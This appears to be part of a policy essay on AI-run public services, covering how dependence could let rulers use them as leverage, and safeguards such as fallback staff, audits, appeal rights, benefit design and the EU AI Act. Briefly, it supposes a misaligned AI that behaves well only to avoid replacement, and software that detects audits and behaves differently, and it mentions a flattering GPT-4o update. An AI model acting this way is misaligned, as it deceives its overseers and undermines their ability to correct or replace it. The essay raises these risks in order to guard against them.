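People who depend on a system also want it to work. If a pension system crashed for a day, the minister would have to explain it on the evening news. Electricity grids and water supplies have engineers on call at night because so many people rely on them. A valued AI service should likewise attract more money for testing and repair than one nobody would miss, and most faults can be repaired without turning the service off.

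Aviation partly supports the argument that people who depend on a system will insist that its faults be corrected. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model within days, although airlines had hundreds of them in service. Flying had become safe largely because passengers and governments demanded it. But the airlines also had thousands of other aircraft, so air travel could continue. And regulators had let the MAX carry passengers for more than four months after the first crash, while Boeing maintained that the aircraft was safe.

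Public pressure for a reliable service works best on faults that most users can see. ChatGPT's users objected within days when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, yet many later defended the model despite its subtler weaknesses. A disability system that pays everyone late will be fixed by the end of the week, but one that wrongly rejects 2,000 people with a rare condition may not be, because the other claimants are content and have good reason to fear an interruption. Demand for reliability could make things worse if a misaligned system behaved well only to stay in use. The system would be extremely reliable for as long as that served its goals, and each good year would make its operator less willing to pay for an alternative.

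Demand for reliability could lead to funding for fallback capacity as well as repairs. In the worked example, raising the fallback from 10 to 80 per cent reduces the cost of a three-month shutdown by $1.05 billion. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the system will have to stop, the expected saving is $52.5 million a year, or a little over $5 per user, not counting any disaster the extra capacity might prevent. Most users would probably agree to pay that if asked. But for years they would see nothing for their money except idle staff and duplicate records, which are the first things a government cuts when it needs savings. An operator that does not want to be replaceable has even less reason to keep them.

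## Rules that keep a service from becoming leverage

A law can protect spare staff and duplicate records from budget cuts, but staff lose skills they don't practise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could leave them less able to recover the aircraft in an emergency. Benefits officers who only watch software decide claims would probably get worse at deciding claims themselves.

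An agency can test whether it can cope without the software by switching it off. Suppose it does so for a week in one of its ten regions, four times a year, while staff handle the claims by hand. If this fallback covers 80 per cent of the service, the drills would cost users about $9 million a year, or less than a dollar each, based on the figures in the earlier shutdown example. They would also show whether the 80 per cent figure is right. A ministry that knows it can cope has less reason to keep a faulty system running.

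The agency could cheat by picking a quiet week or by borrowing staff from the other nine regions, when those staff couldn't help in a national shutdown. An outside auditor should therefore choose the dates and sometimes switch off several regions at once.

### Somewhere else to go

A rival provider makes people less dependent and harder to threaten, much as the Brazilian water tanks did. For a patient to move to another AI clinic, the new clinic's software must be able to read her medical records, and the public money for her care must follow her. Otherwise only people who can pay will be able to leave.

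Two clinics that don't share a blacklist may still be less independent than they look. If both run on the same company's model, one fault could stop both at once. Spreading records across several providers also gives the police more places to look for them.

### Keeping records from the police and the party

A government can use a service to punish protesters only if it can identify them among the service's users. The law could require the police to get a warrant for each person's records and forbid the service from holding data on party membership. For much of their data, Estonian residents can see online which public bodies have looked at it, which is a useful further check. A patient who finds that the interior ministry opened her file the day after a march can show that record to a judge.

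The Henan health codes show what officials can do without such barriers, but researchers haven't measured whether the barriers make people more willing to protest. Governments can also remove them in an emergency. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living around Washington. Deleting records early would protect people better than a promise of secrecy, though doctors need old records to treat chronic illness.

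### A right to the service

People need a way to get a service back after a provider cuts them off. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because someone waiting for an appeal may have nothing to live on.

A right like this weakens the threat of withdrawal. The woman in the earlier example stays at home because marching is worth $50 to her and her expected loss from it is $120. If courts quickly restored the service to four out of five people in her position, her expected loss would fall to $24, and she would march. A legal right may also reduce the credit a ruler gets for providing the service.

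Courts can fail, as the highest Dutch administrative court did in the childcare benefits scandal. An AI service could also avoid appeals by leaving requests undecided. A patient whose request for a scan stays "under review" has no decision to challenge, so the law might treat 30 days of silence as approval. Human review can become a formality if reviewers have three minutes per case and see only what the software recommends. This would be easier to spot if the agency published how often its reviewers overturn the software.

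### Contracts, audits and credit

Outsiders can't check a service run under secret terms, such as those of El Salvador's agreement with Google. Published contracts and audits make it harder for a provider to hide favouritism or a fault. The best evidence comes from Brazil, where the federal government began auditing the spending of municipalities chosen by lottery in 2003. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that voters punished mayors whose audits revealed corruption, especially where a local radio station could report it. Audits may achieve much less where the press is weak or elections are unfair.

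An auditor of an AI clinic could submit pairs of invented patients who are identical except that one lives in a district that votes for the opposition, and compare how long each waits. But software can be designed to detect a test and change its behaviour, as it was in the millions of diesel cars Volkswagen sold that ran more cleanly during emissions tests. Auditors should therefore also check the records of real patients.

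Limits on branding are meant to keep people from feeling grateful to a politician for a public benefit. In 2015 India's Supreme Court barred politicians' photographs from government advertisements, but made an exception for the prime minister, among others. The following year it extended the exception to state leaders and ministers. A rule with such exceptions lets the most powerful person keep claiming credit. Voters need to know which government runs a service in order to judge it, so an assistant should name the responsible ministry when asked, but it doesn't need to praise the president with every payment. Branding limits are probably the weakest safeguard, because a ruler can often stay in power without the public's gratitude.

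### Ways of sharing AI income

The form of a benefit can also protect the people who receive it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to share income if AI and robots take over most work, and ranks them by how much control people get over the capital that produces the income. Ranking them by how easily a ruler could withdraw the benefit gives a slightly different order.

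| Form | How a ruler could take it away |
|---|---|
| Free AI service | Suspend one person's login, immediately and perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Cash payment | Stop the next payment, to one person or to everyone |
| Dividend from a public fund | Approve a smaller dividend, or spend the fund's earnings on something else |
| Shares in each person's name | Freeze the account, or pass a law to tax or seize the shares |
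| Equipment in each person's hands | Send someone to take it |

Trammell and Ho prefer a public fund to cash because a government that owns shares can vote on how companies behave, and it still receives dividends if the companies move abroad. The fund gives the government more control, but it doesn't make the payment to citizens any safer.

Shares in people's own names would be harder to take, though not impossible. In 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers to freeze more than 200 bank accounts linked to protests by truck drivers, and a federal court ruled only in 2024 that the government had invoked those powers unreasonably. People may also sell their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to investors who ended up controlling the companies. Trammell and Ho note that a government could restrict such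 sales.

Trammell and Ho's most extreme option is to give citizens a switch that can shut down or even destroy the machines they own, so they can stop production as striking workers do. The two say that doing this badly would carry immense risks. A blackmailer could use the same switch, and a ruler with a loyal police force could confiscate the switches.

They also think the case against plain cash may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support pensioners and others whose work employers don't much value.

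### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from the earnings of a fund that saves part of the state's oil wealth. For decades a formula set the amount, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend during a budget crisis. One serving and two former state senators sued him and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court (*Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, 2017). The Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017) explains that the fund's income must go through the normal yearly budget, where the governor can veto it. The constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee a dividend.

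Politicians have set the amount ever since. In 2025 Alaskans got $1,000 each, when the old formula would have given them about $3,800 (Bohrer, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*, 2025). That dividend cost $685 million (Juneau Empire, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). Lawmakers had a decent reason to pay less than the formula, which at that rate would have cost about $2.6 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for the state's education and health departments together.

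Elections also seem to affect the size of the dividend. The Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in others. According to the Petersburg Pilot's *Governor vetoes amount of this year's oil check* (2021), a failed vote in 2021 left the dividend at $525, and Governor Mike Dunleavy, who had won office promising full dividends, vetoed it as "a joke". Alaskans eventually got $1,114.

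In April 2026, again in an election year, an Alaska House committee backed a dividend of about $3,800, which would have used nearly half of a $3 billion reserve, while Senate leaders wanted $1,000 (KYUK, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). Residents received the $1,000 that Senate leaders wanted, plus $200 from unexpectedly high oil revenue (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

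When Alaska's politicians cut the dividend, the governor's critics got the same amount as his supporters, and voters could remove the politicians responsible. The cut wasn't meant to punish anyone, but it is evidence that a universal payment can shrink quickly even in a democracy where nearly everyone receives it.

### The proposals of 2026

Most recent plans for sharing AI profits would leave people about as secure as Alaskans.

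The largest is a bill that US senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time tax that would put half the stock of the biggest American AI companies into a public fund. A 5 per cent annual dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. These votes could help the public restrain the companies, but a president who captured the commission would gain influence over most of the firms that might supply AI public services.

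OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as part of a set of ideas it calls early and exploratory. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay returns directly to them, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated the idea of leading AI companies giving the government 5 per cent of their equity, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). At the valuations Sanders uses and the same dividend rate, that stake would pay each American only about $100 a year.

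Nobody would come to depend on $100, but the government might want to protect the value of its shares. Zuckerman (2026) warns in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A treasury that loses money whenever a regulator suspends an AI product has a reason to oppose the suspension, like the shopkeepers in the earlier example. Norway reduces this problem by spreading its oil money over thousands of companies around the world.

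South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested in May that the state use extra tax revenue from the AI boom to pay citizens a dividend. Share prices fell by as much as 5.1 per cent that day, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026), and the president's office called the idea Kim's personal view. In August, the British MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026).

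Individual ownership has made more progress outside these plans. A 2025 US law gives $1,000 in a personal stock-market account to each American child born between 2025 and 2028, but that is far too little to live on.

### When beneficiaries defend a programme

A benefit is safest from a ruler when millions of people would fight to keep it, but people may also fight to keep a bad benefit. The political scientist Paul Pierson studied this effect, called policy feedback. A new programme gives people something to lose and often leads them to organise, and their resistance limits what later governments can do.

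In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson compared Ronald Reagan's attempts to cut benefits with Margaret Thatcher's. When Reagan proposed deep cuts to early-retirement pensions in 1981, the Senate rejected them 96 to 0. Thatcher did shrink a British state pension linked to earnings. It had started only in 1978, so few people were drawing much from it yet. An AI service would probably be easiest to withdraw or correct in its first few years, before people had rearranged their lives around it.

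Alaska's dividend shows the limits of such resistance. Almost every household wants a bigger payment, but many also want good schools, and the state has no income tax to fund them. If the courts had barred politicians from overriding the formula, recipients would have been safer, but schools might have lost funding.

The law can ease the tension by giving people a right to the benefit without protecting the system that delivers it. It could guarantee a disabled man his money by the third of each month and leave the agency free to replace the software. The supplier's contract could expire every four years unless an outside review approved its renewal, while his right to the money continued. This should work well for payments but less well for an AI companion or tutor, because users may want that particular one, as many of GPT-4o's users did.

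### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. The reason, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, is that people who apply for such help are "typically dependent" on it and in a vulnerable position.

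The Act requires these systems to keep logs and to let a human overseer stop them. Before using one, public bodies must assess its effect on people's rights. They must also tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, and those people can then ask for an explanation. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, 2026). The amended text, from the Council of the EU (2026), sets the following dates.

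| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk systems that decide on benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, probably including many AI doctors |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

An agency that installs a benefits system in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. The rule may encourage agencies to buy early and then avoid improvements.

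The ban on social scoring comes closest to addressing the threat described earlier. It forbids treating people badly because of their behaviour in an unrelated setting. That would probably cover stopping a woman's housing benefit because she joined a march, but an official could say the payment was stopped for a fraud check, and someone would have to prove otherwise.

Many helpful systems fall outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, software that ranks applicants for social housing is high-risk, but software that identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as its results don't affect who gets the care. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't require an authority to keep enough staff to pay benefits afterwards. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* finds the Act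 disappointing at first, but still calls it a "remarkable step forward" that addresses many known problems with automated decisions.

### Governments that would refuse

An autocrat would never willingly accept a court that could overrule him on a matter he cared about. He also would not keep his security police out of a database that might identify the next organiser, or let an independent clinic treat the people he wanted to punish.

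The ruler might welcome some of the other safeguards. Backup staff protect him from an embarrassing outage, and audits can catch officials who steal from him. China has let citizens sue local officials since 1990, and the central government can learn from these cases which officials are causing trouble. An AI service could likewise have an excellent process for appealing clerical errors but no way to appeal political orders.

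Outsiders can demand more of a government while it still needs their money or technology. The development bank CAF, whose loans pay for much of DoctorSV, could make its loans conditional on the government publishing its contracts and letting independent researchers study the results. An AI company could forbid police use of its service and keep a log of rule changes outside the country, though the government might switch to a freely available model. Foreign governments could attach the same terms to aid or export finance. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act covers systems placed on the EU market, wherever the supplier is based. A European firm could therefore still sell a dictatorship a system without these protections for use in its own country.

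Such conditions failed in Chad. The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline there after the government passed a law reserving most of the revenue for health, education and other ways of reducing poverty. Once the oil money arrived, the government changed the law to allow more spending on security. The bank suspended its lending in 2006 and negotiated a new agreement. After Chad again failed to keep its promises, the bank withdrew in 2008, and Chad repaid the loans early.

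Conditions a government must meet before it gets the money should last longer. For example, a lender could withhold the first payment until every patient can download her own medical records. A later government would find it hard to collect all those copies.
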